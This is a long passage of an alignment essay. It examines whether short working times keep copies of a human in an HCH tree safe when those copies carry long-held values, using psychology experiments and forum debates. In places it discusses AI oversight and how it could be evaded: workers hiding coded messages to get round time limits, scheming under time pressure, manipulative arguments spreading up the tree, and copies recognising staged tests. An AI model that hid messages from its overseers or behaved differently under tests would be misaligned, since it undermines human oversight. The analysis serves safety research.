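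Real cases usually lie somewhere in between. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) has a simple way to model them. With probability $q$, a question puts all the workers into a state of shared failure, in which each one errs with probability $r$. Otherwise each errs with probability $p$. If $M(x)$ is the chance that a majority is wrong when the workers err independently at rate $x$, then the overall failure rate is

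$$(1-q)\,M(p) + q\,M(r)$$

If the individual failure rate stays at 1% but half of it comes from questions that everyone is certain to fail ($q = 0.005$ and $r = 1$), a majority of three is wrong about 0.51% of the time. Adding voters can't remove the 0.5% that comes from those questions, though it could remove the remaining 0.01%.

Voting can even make bad answers more likely. If a certain kind of question leads each copy to a bad answer 80% of the time, a majority of three gives the bad answer 90% of the time and a majority of nine gives it 98% of the time. Christiano's example of ten copies who all receive the same bad argument has the same problem.

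Perfect copies of Hugh in identical rooms, with identical questions, would presumably write nearly identical answers. Someone would have to vary the wording of the questions or the order of the search results to make mistakes in an HCH tree independent. That might help with a misread rental listing, but it wouldn't do much about a conviction Hugh has held for twenty years.

Language models show this split between random and shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the random scatter of separately drawn answers was almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03), so averaging removes it. But the average errors of two different models on the same question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme questions, and averaging more models does little to reduce this shared error.

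The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, so no vote among them could have produced the right answers to those problems.

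These are mistakes about facts and sums, some of which may come from misleading questions, so they don't measure shared goals. But the models compared had different designs and often different makers. The copies in an HCH tree have the same parents, schooling and slaughterhouse in their past, so we should expect them to have more in common than those models do.

### What the time limit still does

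A defender of short working times can accept all this and reasonably reply that Hugh's stored strategies come from an ordinary life. They help him win an argument with his sister or tilt a ranking of caterers, but nobody has experience manipulating a tree of his own copies. Hugh would need a new plan for anything ambitious, which takes time to make.

Hiding a plan also takes time. Carlsmith gives the example of a murder suspect questioned about the night of the crime. An innocent man only has to remember what he did, while the murderer has to invent an evening and keep the details consistent, which gets harder the less time he has. For the same reason, Carlsmith lists time pressure among the relatively straightforward ways to discourage scheming in models, along with limiting their computing power and making them plan on a scratchpad that people can read. He adds that these measures mustn't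 make the models too much less capable, or developers won't want to use them.

A node can't build on earlier attempts either. Someone who worked in the tree for a year would learn which suggestions get through and who checks the figures. If a checker throws out Hugh's ranking of the caterers, the copy who wrote it never finds out, and the next copy makes the same attempt. This lack of learning also hurts honest work. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that if one saved mind does everything through brief copies, nobody gets to keep what the copies learn. The best all-rounder may be much worse at each job than a copy who has specialized in it. He also argued that workers can share all their values and still coordinate badly, which suggests that a common aim isn't enough for 111,111 copies of Hugh to conspire competently.

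Finally, brief copies are bad at dealing with surprises, and the people running the tree can take advantage of this. They can change the format of the questions or add a new check, and the next copy of Hugh will start from the same saved state, with fifteen minutes to notice the change. They can also experiment on him. Shulman suggested putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations before trusting them with anything. Someone could swap the menus of two caterers, leave the prices alone, and ask a fresh copy to rank them again. If the bean chilli comes first both times, they have learned something about every copy in the tree. Hugh might have resolved in advance to behave differently whenever a question looked like a test, but each copy would have to recognize the test from that one question, with no memory of earlier ones.

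## What quick human decisions reveal about long-held values

The symmetry objection depends on a claim about people, and psychologists have tested parts of it. The modest version is that stored dispositions guide quick choices. The much stronger version is that people can pursue a long-range aim through many short tasks with no contact between them. If only the modest version is true, Hugh may still tilt a ranking of caterers towards the bean chilli, but he couldn't get meat out of every school in the country.

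### Chess at seven seconds a move

Chess players build their skill over years, and tournaments record how well they use it under time pressure. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) compared players' results in blitz chess with their ratings in ordinary tournament chess. Blitz players get five minutes each, less than 5% of the normal time. This is about 7.5 seconds per move, according to The Chess Drum's *Does Speed Kill?* (2004).

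Burns found that chess players rank in much the same order in blitz as in their ratings, which suggests that chess skill depends mainly on recognizing positions. Nobody can search very far through moves and replies in 7.5 seconds per move, so if skill depended mainly on searching, blitz should change the order a good deal. Across three samples of blitz tournaments, blitz performance accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Blitz also narrowed the gaps between players, though less so among the strongest, so searching does contribute something.

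The 81% figure compares players with each other. It doesn't mean that a player in a hurry keeps 81% of his strength. If blitz made every player exactly 300 rating points worse, the correlation would be perfect even though they would all be playing much worse chess.

Following one player is more informative. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) reports that Garry Kasparov's rated skill was only about 100 points lower when he played half a dozen other grandmasters at once, with little time to look ahead in any of the games. That drop would have taken him from first in the world to around tenth, a real loss, but he would still have been far better than almost anyone with unlimited time.

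Blitz chess players can apply years of learning in a few seconds. But that learning is mostly knowledge that would serve any goal, and everyone in a blitz tournament already wants to win, so blitz games can't show whether people's aims hold up under time pressure as well as their skills do.

### Reusing an earlier answer

In *Remembrance of inferences past*, Dasgupta and colleagues (2018) extended Gershman and Goodman's work on reused answers. In three experiments, people answered two related questions about natural scenes, one after the other, and the structure of the first question systematically affected their answers to the second.

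Suppose someone sees a photograph of a kitchen and is asked how likely it is that a small appliance is just out of view. He thinks of a kettle, a toaster and perhaps a blender, and estimates the probability. When the next question is about appliances or crockery, he can start from that estimate instead of imagining the whole kitchen again. If the wording of the first question had led him to think of unlikely appliances, his second answer would be less accurate too.

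*Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, an earlier version of the work, also reported two experiments, one of which used a distracting mental task. They suggested that people store a summary of the possibilities they considered rather than the possibilities themselves. In the kitchen example, he would remember the figure but not the toaster.

If this is also true of older conclusions, it matters for anyone who wants to check Hugh's work. The copy who wrote that he would be lonely in Porto could report his conclusion in four minutes, but he might not be able to reconstruct all the evenings that led to it, or notice that some of them had nothing to do with language. However, these experiments covered two questions in one sitting, so they are weak evidence about a conclusion that someone reached twenty years ago.

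### Picking a goal by habit

Researchers who study learning and decisions distinguish two ways of choosing an action, which correspond closely to amortized and direct optimization. A person can rely on a stored value, which rises when an action turns out well and falls when it doesn't, or plan ahead using what they know about how the world works. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, explain how people might combine the two. An experienced journalist wants interviews because they have been useful before, so she doesn't have to work out from scratch each morning that she should get them. But she does have to plan how to get them, because reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident.

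This closely resembles the symmetry objection, according to which Hugh also has his goal ready and can spend his minutes working out how to achieve it.

In *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015), Cushman and Morris tested whether people choose goals this way. On each round of a game, the player chose between two of four numbered actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state and others to a red one, so the choice showed which colour the player was aiming for. Occasionally the game sent the player to a green state instead, which was equally likely whichever action they chose.

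Suppose a player picks action 1, lands on green by accident and gets a reward there. What should she do next time?

- If she plans carefully, the reward makes no difference, since every action is equally likely to lead to green.
- If she simply repeats actions that have paid off, she becomes more likely to pick action 1.
- If she has stored a value for the *goal* of reaching blue, she becomes more likely to pick action 3 as well, although she didn't use it and blue had nothing to do with the reward.

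Cushman and Morris found the pattern we would expect if people store goals. They concluded that people can choose a goal by habit and still plan flexibly to reach it, and that they do so without being told to.

What looks like a stored value could instead be a planner choosing a whole memorized sequence of actions at once. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, ran two further experiments to separate these explanations and found evidence that people do both. This supports the case for stored values, but it also means that some apparent habits in such games are planned sequences.

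#### What time pressure does to the mix

In the local-computation argument, a short working time reduces a worker's capacity. Experiments that Kool and colleagues review suggest that it also changes what he relies on. In a three-step game, Keramati and colleagues found that people planned one step ahead and used stored values for the step after that. Under time pressure, they stopped planning and used stored values for both steps. Otto and colleagues got a similar result by having people remember two numbers while playing. The players' choices showed strong reliance on stored values and almost no planning.

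These experiments are awkward for the local-computation argument, because hurrying a worker seems to make him rely more on what he brought to the task. But fifteen minutes is plenty of time to plan through a three-step game. A person comparing five caterers probably has time both to plan and to draw on what he brought, and the experiments don't show that he would work from habit alone.

Another experiment in the review resembles the weekend Hugh might spend planning before anyone copies him. Gershman, Markman and Otto first taught people that action A was better than action B at the start of a small game. Later, the players separately learned that A led to the worse of two places. When they returned to the start, they had shifted towards B, even though they had never played the whole route with this new information.

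Distracting participants while they learned about the two places made the shift smaller, and a short rest before the final test made it larger. Distracting them during the test had no effect. They had apparently worked out the consequences in advance, partly while resting, and had little left to work out when they had to choose. Hugh has had decades of quiet moments, on walks and in the shower, to do the same kind of thinking before his time limit begins.

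#### How firmly people hold a stored goal

*Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior* (Ballard, Waskom and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a goal learned through rewards fades as soon as the rewards stop. On each trial, the 86 participants saw a field of moving shapes and a symbol indicating whether to judge their color, shape or direction of motion. A correct answer had an 85% chance of earning a reward under one of these rules and a 15% chance under the other two. After six blocks of 96 trials, participants took a six-minute break and then did two more blocks, knowing that they could no longer earn money.

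Participants remained better at the rule that used to earn high rewards. Their odds of a correct answer were 15% higher than under the other rules, and they responded 1.7% faster. Both differences are small, since accuracy in the task was around 75%, where 15% higher odds adds only about two and a half percentage points.

Ballard and colleagues had also expected the favored rule to interfere with the others, but the evidence for this was much weaker. Players were a little slower to apply a rule that competed with the favored one, and only while the rewards lasted. Even then, they could switch away from the favored rule as quickly as they switched between the other two. This suggests that a person can have a lasting preference for one goal and still follow instructions to pursue another, which gives HCH some support. The support is limited because the players formed their preference in a single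 laboratory session, while Hugh has had twenty years to form his views on meat.

People can also be stubborn about goals they have barely begun. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between two goals to pursue later, and learned what each would require either before or after choosing. Those who had already chosen tended to keep their goal once they saw what it would require, even though they had not yet put any work into it. Children did this too. People are often much more flexible about means. Someone who has decided on lasagne and finds the shop out of pasta sheets may drive to another shop before considering a curry.

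This stubbornness might make brief thinkers safer. Hugh could adopt "find the best-value caterer" as his goal when he reads the question, and then ignore whatever doesn't bear on it. In one study that Holton and colleagues cite, the people most committed to their chosen goal were the worst at reporting what they had seen of the alternatives. They also cite the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people take up a sport for exercise or company, but mostly want to win once a game is under way.

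How far this protects the tree probably depends on the question. If a copy of Hugh has to add up five invoices, the task determines what a good answer is, and his views on meat don't affect it. "Best value" is much less specific, so he needs his older values even to work out what the task is, including whether health counts and how much.

### Generosity and honesty

Coloured states are very different from the values people would worry about in an HCH tree. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) studied cooperation, which is closer to those values, in a game where four anonymous people each decided how much money to give to a common project. Those who had to decide quickly gave more than those who had to wait. The proposed explanation was that cooperating usually benefits people in everyday life, so they learn it as a default and follow it when they decide too quickly to calculate.

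This result did not replicate when *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 preregistered studies, in a project proposed by Samantha Bouwmeester and Peter Verkoeijen. It would have been nearly ideal evidence for the symmetry objection, because it would have shown a value that people learned over years becoming *more* visible when time is short.

The original analysis counted only people who obeyed the time limits. When the replication did the same, hurried people gave 10.37 percentage points more, compared with 15.31 in the original. But time pressure had little or no effect once the replication also included people who had missed the limits (Medical Xpress, 2017).

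It may seem odd that leaving out the disobedient could create an effect from nothing, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose 100 people play under each condition. Half of them are naturally quick and give 75% of their money, and the other half are naturally slow and give 45%. The time limit doesn't change what anybody gives. Everyone manages to wait when told to, so the people in that condition give 60% on average. In the hurried condition, all 50 quick people answer in time but only 10 of the slow ones do. The average among those 60 people is

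$$\frac{50 \times 75 + 10 \times 45}{60} = 70\%$$

These invented figures produce a ten-point difference even though hurrying had no effect on anyone. *Registered Replication Report* concluded that the real results fit this kind of selection bias, with no causal effect of time pressure on cooperation.

This evidence gives no good reason to think that haste makes people more generous. The replication doesn't support the local-computation argument either, because hurried people in this game gave about as much as everyone else. That is what we would expect if they were acting on a stored disposition, though they could also have given the same amount by quickly thinking it through from scratch.

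An average can also stay flat because people change in opposite directions, and there is some evidence of this for honesty. *When honest people cheat, and cheaters are honest* (Speer, Smidts and Boksem, 2020) measured brain activity in people who had chances to cheat, including in two areas associated with cognitive control, the ability to override a first impulse. These areas were more active when frequent cheaters were honest and when generally honest people cheated. The paper concluded that neither honesty nor dishonesty inherently requires self-control, and that the effect of self-control depends on a person's "moral default".

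Researchers argued for years about whether self-control makes people honest. In their review *Cognitive control and dishonesty* (2022), Speer and colleagues credit progress on this question to newer methods that examine individual choices to cheat or not, whereas earlier work compared people with each other.

The study related honesty to brain activity, not to deadlines, so it doesn't establish that rushing the human in an HCH tree would keep an honest Hugh honest and a dishonest one dishonest. If rushing did have that effect, the time limit would make it more important to pick the right Hugh. Time pressure may well leave less room for self-control, but fifteen minutes is ample time to override an impulse, and an honest man could use it to talk himself into dishonesty.

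### Ten minutes each on the same problem

People can hold an aim for a very long time. Holton and colleagues mention Saint Simeon Stylites, who spent 36 years living on a pillar in the desert for his faith. But Simeon could remember the day before, while workers who are replaced every fifteen minutes can't remember what their predecessors did. His example therefore doesn't show whether such workers could make progress towards a long-held aim. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment that wasn't about hidden goals.

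*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an experiment in which 103 volunteer programmers took turns on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing code. A simple example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The experiment ran from September to November 2018. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Every ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over the document and the code, until someone computed the right answer.

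The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one of these programmers working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The relay looks much worse, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the players spread their time unevenly and only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans think the relay was probably less efficient, but they didn't run a rigorous comparison, and experienced teams might do better.

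#### What the players brought and what they lost

Each player had years of programming experience, which helped immediately whenever the next step was clear. One player recalled reading in the notes that a problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The player wrote one within ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Players also brought sensible working habits. Without instructions from the organizers, they began marking their notes with square brackets and crossing out dead ends, so that later players could see what to skip.

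Players lost a lot at each handover. Sometimes a player opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it took the full ten minutes. In the longest chain, which had 41 players, one line of code wrongly ruled out a digit, and the error was still there when the last player finished. Someone who understood both the problem and the code might have found it, but nobody had time to understand both.

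It might help if all 41 players were copies of one person, such as Hugh, because each would at least understand the others' abbreviations. But the player who encountered the ten-page document said the relay felt much like returning to one of his own projects after a break and having to work out from poor notes what he had been doing. Better notes don't always help either. Goldhaber and Evans mention research in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. Including a theory of why a strategy worked could make the next person do worse, and the researchers suspected that people with a theory stopped experimenting too soon.

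#### Could a hidden aim survive this?

All 41 players in the longest chain wanted the same thing and could write to each other openly, but a one-line mistake still made them fail. A group of Hughs with a secret plan couldn't write openly, because the people running the tree could read their notes. If the plan had many steps that each depended on how the last one went, I would expect it to fail for the same reasons the relay did.

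A simple tilt, such as Hugh's preference for meals with less meat, is different because nobody has to pass anything on to the next person. The relay doesn't test this, since its players shared an aim only because the problem was written at the top of the document. It was also a chain, so one person's confusion became the next person's starting point. Goldhaber and Evans note that Ought's later experiments used trees instead.

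A better test of whether long-held values tilt quick decisions would give people who have been vegetarian for twenty years and people who eat meat fifteen minutes each to rank caterers on value for money, with no mention of diet. Other people, who don't know the purpose of the experiment, would combine each group's rankings into contracts for school lunches. If the vegetarians' contracts included less meat, the effects of a long-held value would have added up across people who worked separately.

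Even that would not establish the stronger claim, because every vegetarian would be biased in the same direction for the same reason. To test whether workers pursue a long-range aim, the experimenters would need an aim that requires different workers to do different things. For example, a group might want a particular firm to win, which would require some of them to praise its menus and others to criticize its rival's accounts. Each worker would see only one small question and would have to guess which role to play. No one in the experiments here had to do that.

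## What the proponents of HCH relied on

Most of the reasons people gave for thinking HCH might be safe concern who Hugh is and how he answers questions, not how little time he has. If Hugh keeps most of his old values when he works for only fifteen minutes, that is a problem for anyone who trusted HCH because of the short time limit.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assessed HCH as part of *imitative amplification*, a form of iterated amplification in which the model trains purely by imitation. A perfectly trained model would be as good or as bad as HCH, and Hubinger thought HCH's quality probably depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow.

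An HCH tree built from a Hugh who passes on only the arguments he can check would be much safer than one built from a Hugh who passes on any argument that persuades him, even if both were equally kind and had the same fifteen minutes.

Hubinger is hopeful because HCH contains only humans, and developers can control what those humans do. All the *optimization power*, the effort that pushes the answers in one direction or another, should therefore come from people. He contrasts this with memetic selection, in which ideas spread because they get people to repeat them. He grants that the humans might follow a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, but says there are possible ways to deal with this. His argument doesn't depend on whether each person has ten minutes or ten days.

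He does want the trained model to be *myopic*, by which he means that it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the output's consequences. This restricts what the model aims at, however long it runs. It doesn't change Hugh's own aims, so a perfectly myopic imitator of Hugh would still put the bean chilli first.

### Bob, Alice and 100 million questions

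William Saunders, another AI safety researcher, thought people misunderstood why HCH might be safe. He described three versions of the "human" at a node.

In the first, *Mechanical Turk*, named after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a worker called Bob sees only a question in ordinary language, thinks for a short time, and either answers or sends subquestions to other workers. A defender of this version could say that Bob means well and thinks with human concepts in a human way. He also has to write to the other workers in plain language, so someone could read the messages. This might keep the tree's reasoning close to normal human reasoning, and so closer to human values. Bob's short working time is part of the description, but Saunders doesn't list it among the reasons for trusting the result.

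The second version, *Lookup Table*, removes Bob. A team of safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible questions, which they believe cover all human reasoning. For each one, they write the subquestions to ask and some simple code for combining the answers. The "human" in HCH is now just a search through this table. Any confidence in it has to come from what Alice's team knows about AI safety, what they have proved about the system, and how it has performed in demonstrations.

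The third version, *Overseer's Manual*, brings Bob back because the table would be too large to write. Alice's team writes a manual on how to split up questions, Bob studies it carefully, and the team monitors his work. The team has also run many experiments on people like Bob, so it has a good idea of what he will do. Saunders compares Bob to a translator. Nobody could write out the German for every ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate whichever sentence comes up. Safety again comes from the team's preparation, including its understanding of Bob.

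Saunders thought the Mechanical Turk version was incomplete. It might be safer than a computation with no people in it, but he would find it hard to trust as it grew, because the workers could hand control to an unsafe process, deliberately or by accident. For example, Bob might start following a procedure that gives excellent answers but that he doesn't understand. Saunders thought Alice's design work, if done well, could enable the tree to avoid this.

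The lookup table is a useful test of the local-computation argument because its nodes do almost no fresh thinking. If short computation made a node safe, the table would be safe no matter who wrote it. But if one of Alice's colleagues shared Hugh's views on meat and wrote the entries about catering, every answer on that subject would favor those views, even though each took only a few thousandths of a second. The table is almost purely amortized optimization, so it can be trusted only as far as the people who filled it in.

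Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, replied that the second and third versions also give something up. He quoted Daniel Dewey, who had liked Christiano's approach because a system that learned to reason in ways people endorse might cope with problems nobody had foreseen. The alternative was for researchers to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building anything. Wei Dai asked whether the scheme had returned to that alternative if Bob merely unpacks a table that Alice wrote.

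Saunders agreed that to some extent it has. But Bob can notice a typing error in a question and answer it correctly anyway, which a bare table can't do unless someone has added the misspelled version. The team could add such versions automatically, along with a thousand questions that check whether something has gone wrong. Saunders conceded that workers who see only a little text, as in a variant designed to make them harder to attack, can also notice and correct less.

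This exchange complicates the idea that HCH rested on trust in people, because there are two sets of people to trust. The first version depends mostly on Bob's decency, and the other two depend mostly on Alice's competence. Wei Dai's objection suggests that a tree needs some of both. A manual that covers everything needs to be free of mistakes, but if it leaves some decisions to Bob's judgment, the goals he formed over forty years can influence them.

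### Why ten minutes

In October 2019, a commenter on an open thread about AI alignment asked about almost exactly this difference in working time. The commenter imagined a model trained, with no special safety measures, to answer any question as an average human might after ten minutes of thought. The operator could raise the thinking time, $t$, without limit. The commenter asked whether it would still make sense to split a question among many ten-minute runs, or whether a single run with $t$ set to 1,000 days would be no more dangerous.

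The first reply was that the time restriction is normally a cost-saving measure and not a safety measure. If training takes a billion examples, then examples of ten minutes' thought are much easier to collect. The difference is easy to work out:

$$10^9 \times 10 \text{ minutes} \approx 19{,}000 \text{ years}$$

$$10^9 \times 1{,}000 \text{ days} \approx 2.7 \text{ billion years}$$

According to this reply, the pieces need only be long enough for a person to get some meaningful work done after reading the question.

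The reply named an *honesty criterion* as the safety measure instead. Training should produce a worker that only tries to answer the question and doesn't hide coded messages in its answers. This matters more than a limit on running time because workers who can pass coded messages can get around the limit. A plan that needs five hours could be spread over twenty fifteen-minute nodes if each passed its progress to the next in code. The time limit in the local-computation argument therefore works only if the workers are honest.

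A later comment briefly mentions a possible safety benefit of short pieces of work. If thinkers regularly have to write down their progress, their thinking might be easier to inspect, and they might have less chance to start a hidden process of their own. This would be useful, but it comes from the writing, so a person who worked for a month and filed complete notes every fifteen minutes would provide much the same benefit. Someone would still have to check that the notes were honest.

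The rest of the exchange was about whether a model of ten minutes' thought could be run for longer. One side thought that a simulated brain would take more steps of the same kind. The other compared it to learning a curve from examples, which predicts well only near those examples. If people think in ways on day 900 that they never do in the first ten minutes, a model won't learn them from ten-minute examples. The commenter who had asked the question then pointed out that such examples would be a tiny part of the training data. Most of it would be ordinary human writing, including papers that took someone a year, so even a model of ten minutes' thought would have learned from much longer thinking, as Hugh has.

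The same explanation for short working times appears in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky understood from conversations with Christiano that each simulated person could work for only a day, because there would be too few training examples if each needed a month. In replies added throughout the text, Christiano said in general that Yudkowsky hadn't described his current beliefs accurately, but he didn't object to this point.

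In one of those replies, Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for as long as he likes, but he expected that people with only a short time each would eventually reach good enough answers too. He was talking about the quality of the answers, but long human thinking would be an odd standard to choose if he thought it made Hugh dangerous.

### Short lives as a guard against drift

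People interested in HCH suggested one use of short working times that is clearly about safety, which is to stop a person's values from changing while he works. A commenter sketched an argument for this using a system of many short-lived copies of a person called Som, each of whom reads a page of text and thinks for perhaps an hour.

The argument is an induction. Almost no page of text from outside the system could corrupt Som's values within an hour. A Som whose values are intact won't write a page that corrupts the next Som, so the next one is also intact when he writes his own page, and so on through the system. The commenter considered the argument unfinished and wanted only to show that an argument for confidence was possible, so that researchers might someday have better grounds for confidence than having run out of ways to break the scheme.

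"Almost no" has to mean something very strict here. Suppose that each of the 111,111 nodes in the earlier example independently has one chance in 100,000 of receiving a corrupting page. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{111{,}111} \approx 67\%$$

One corrupted copy doesn't have to ruin the final answer, since the copies above him might notice the corruption. But the argument is that intact copies never produce corrupting pages, and it doesn't cover what happens after the first failure.

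The commenter had allowed that other powerful reasoners could write a page that corrupts Som. Wei Dai thought a model of Som and some fairly crude optimization would be enough, so whoever ran the system would need a large technological lead over everyone else. He also pointed out that someone out in the world could ask the system a series of innocent-looking questions, use the answers to build a corrupting page, and submit that. To rule this out, one would have to stop all information flowing from the first answer to the next question, or else show that human civilization, which the information passes through in between, wouldn't corrupt anything either.

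His objection about the messages inside the system matters most for brief thinkers. To do several years' worth of human thinking, the copies have to pass on what they have worked out. One copy might have a mistaken philosophical epiphany that damages his values, then send it to the others. Averaging several runs would remove the effect of a chance epiphany, but not of a tendency to accept certain bad arguments, which Som may have naturally or because his environment is so strange. An hour is long enough for someone to be convinced by an argument he was already inclined to believe.

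The commenter called these objections reasonable and had no good answer to them. Wei Dai doubted that anyone could give a rigorous argument of this kind without understanding how to tell good philosophical reasoning from bad, and he wasn't optimistic about reaching that understanding either.

#### Ten thousand years or a week

Some safety proposals leave important decisions to an idealized version of a person who has had a very long time to think. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about value drift for years, objected that "more thinking" can mean changing one's own values as well as solving particular problems. He thought that asking what a copy of him would do after thinking about morality for ten thousand years invited drift. It seemed much safer to him to ask ten copies of himself to spend a week each on ten theorems and return a proof or a counterexample.

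These examples differ in more than time. Armstrong suggests judging such cases by the length of thought, the nature of the problem and the amount of information that comes out. Working on a theorem gives a mathematician little reason to reconsider what he cares about, and other people can check the proof. If the ten copies spent their week on whether animals have rights, some might well end it with different values. The Porto and caterer questions are somewhere between the two, and fifteen minutes on either would probably change Hugh's values very little.

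In the comments, Wei Dai asked why the idealized person couldn't spend his first few years working out how to prevent drift. Armstrong replied that he barely trusted himself to do this, and expected to fail with only the resources inside the simulation. He thought other people might help. He added that everyone would see the problem with locking AI safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, but that people are more willing to accept the idea when the house is a simulation. Another commenter imagined a virtual town with at least thirty researchers, friends and relatives, because a person alone for years would probably go mad.

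A copy of Hugh that works for only fifteen minutes avoids most of this. He doesn't have time to go mad from loneliness, and the next copy starts from the same saved state. This is a good safety argument for short working times, probably the best one. But the time limit preserves whatever values Hugh had when he was copied. If he had spent twenty years wanting to end meat-eating, every copy will want that too, and none will have time to reflect long enough to change his mind. Shulman's short-lived police would stay loyal to a bad government in the same way.

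The Som argument therefore starts from two assumptions, that ordinary pages of text are harmless and that Som's values were good before he read anything. Its author discussed only the first. In an inductive safety argument, a starting assumption is called a *base case*, and the important one for HCH is that the individual worker can be trusted. If that is false, the induction still works, but it shows that bad values are preserved from one copy to the next.

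### Copies who agree with each other

Stored values also came up in a debate about whether HCH would have the same problems as human organizations. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that it would. Wei Dai thought Wentworth had overlooked an important difference: copies of one person all want the same things.

Wei Dai reasoned from economics. Theories of why firms exist, and why markets waste so much, depend on people having different interests. For example, a supplier exaggerates his costs, or an employee takes credit for a colleague's idea. If everybody wanted the same outcome, most of the waste those theories explain would disappear. A tree of Hughs also has, in theory, an unlimited supply of free labour. Wei Dai was quite sceptical of HCH overall, but he wanted to know why shared aims and free labour still wouldn't be enough.

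Wentworth answered that much of the trouble in organizations comes from people not knowing things. He had worked at startups of around twenty people who basically wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about what each of them could do. They replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. The residents already trusted each other to report honestly. The charge helped because they couldn't easily tell how much someone else valued a walk with a friend.

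Copies of Hugh would have less to find out about each other than the residents did, because the residents had different lives. But the copy who priced flats in Porto still couldn't tell whether another hour on rents would be worth more than an hour on taxes.

Wentworth also gave an example of memetic selection, which Hubinger hoped to keep out. A copy far down the tree ignores his task and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If people are inclined to pass the argument on, it travels up whether or not it is true. A very large tree produces many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that people found hardest to ignore. This could happen even if every copy meant well. If Wentworth is right, choosing good humans isn't enough to ensure that all the optimization power comes from them, and how they decide what to pass on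 matters a great deal.

Wei Dai counted shared values as an advantage. Shared values can help only if the brief thinkers still hold them during their short task. The same condition applies to the copies in Hanson's sealed safe.

### Good people who can't see the whole

A tree made up entirely of good people might still not do good. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine training good people to operate the parts of a computer by hand, writing and erasing symbols according to rules. If the computer were running a dangerous AI, their goodness would have no effect on it, because none of them would know what the symbols meant. Letting them write a different symbol whenever they liked wouldn't help, since they couldn't tell which symbols would make things better.

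Yudkowsky's example of a difficult task was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that takes some calculus to understand. Suppose the workers know only arithmetic at the start of their day and can learn algebra by the end of it. Yudkowsky doubted that any number of them could invent this method unless they were blindly running some larger process that did understand calculus. He also questioned why that process would share their values, since an agent's good intentions apply to the things the agent understands.

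Christiano agreed that good workers could end up running a process that isn't good. He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can break up difficult thinking, and he proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and then trying them. He expected such a system could handle tasks that looked harder to him than the calculus example. The relay of programmers later that year gives Yudkowsky some support, though its players worked in a chain and had ten minutes each instead of a day.

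On Yudkowsky's argument, short working times look like a disadvantage. He was willing to believe that a civilization of *long-lived* Paul Christianos could do "nice things", because they would have time to understand what they were building. If each of them had only a day, they would lose that understanding, and with it much of what their good values could have achieved. A short working time would weaken a simple prejudice much less. Hugh can favour bean chilli without knowing what the ranking is for, but to stop the tree from doing something terrible, he would have to recognize that it was about to.

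### How far trust was the base case

The record gives fairly good support to the reading that trust was the base case. The proponents' reasons for thinking HCH safe were mostly about the workers or the people who instructed them, and they justified short tasks mostly by the cost of training data.

Christiano's own explanation, in his replies to Yudkowsky, is closer to the local-computation argument than anything in Hubinger or Saunders. He said that a system goes wrong because something inside it is optimizing for the wrong thing. His plan was to start with weak agents that do no "problematic optimization" internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding any such optimization, and repeat. This relies on each worker being free of problematic optimization, and a defender could say that short working times help to keep it that way.

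Whether a brief human thinker is free of problematic optimization depends on what the term covers. If it means a search for ways to reach a bad goal, then a brief Hugh who ranks the caterers by habit is free of it, though the tree still buys beans for the wrong reason. If it includes acting on an aim he formed twenty years ago, someone has to find out what Hugh's aims are before the first step is complete. Christiano didn't say which he meant. He said that his agents were weak, which is different from being brief, and in these replies he never gave a short working time as the reason they would be safe.

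This record is limited evidence because it consists largely of forum posts and comments by a small number of people, some of them critics. The remark that time limits are "normally" for saving costs is one commenter's impression. Some people who took HCH seriously, such as Saunders, didn't want to rely on Bob's good intentions alone, but none of them argued that an untrustworthy person would become safe if he had only ten minutes.

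Yudkowsky wrote that an exact imitation of a human would be as trustworthy as the original. He was the most specific about whom he would trust, naming Christiano and Carl Shulman as people he would be willing to give "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back. But clearing even a hundred people as trustworthy enough to take part in such a system sounded to him like an enormous thing to ask.

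## Giving each person too little to bring a lifetime to bear

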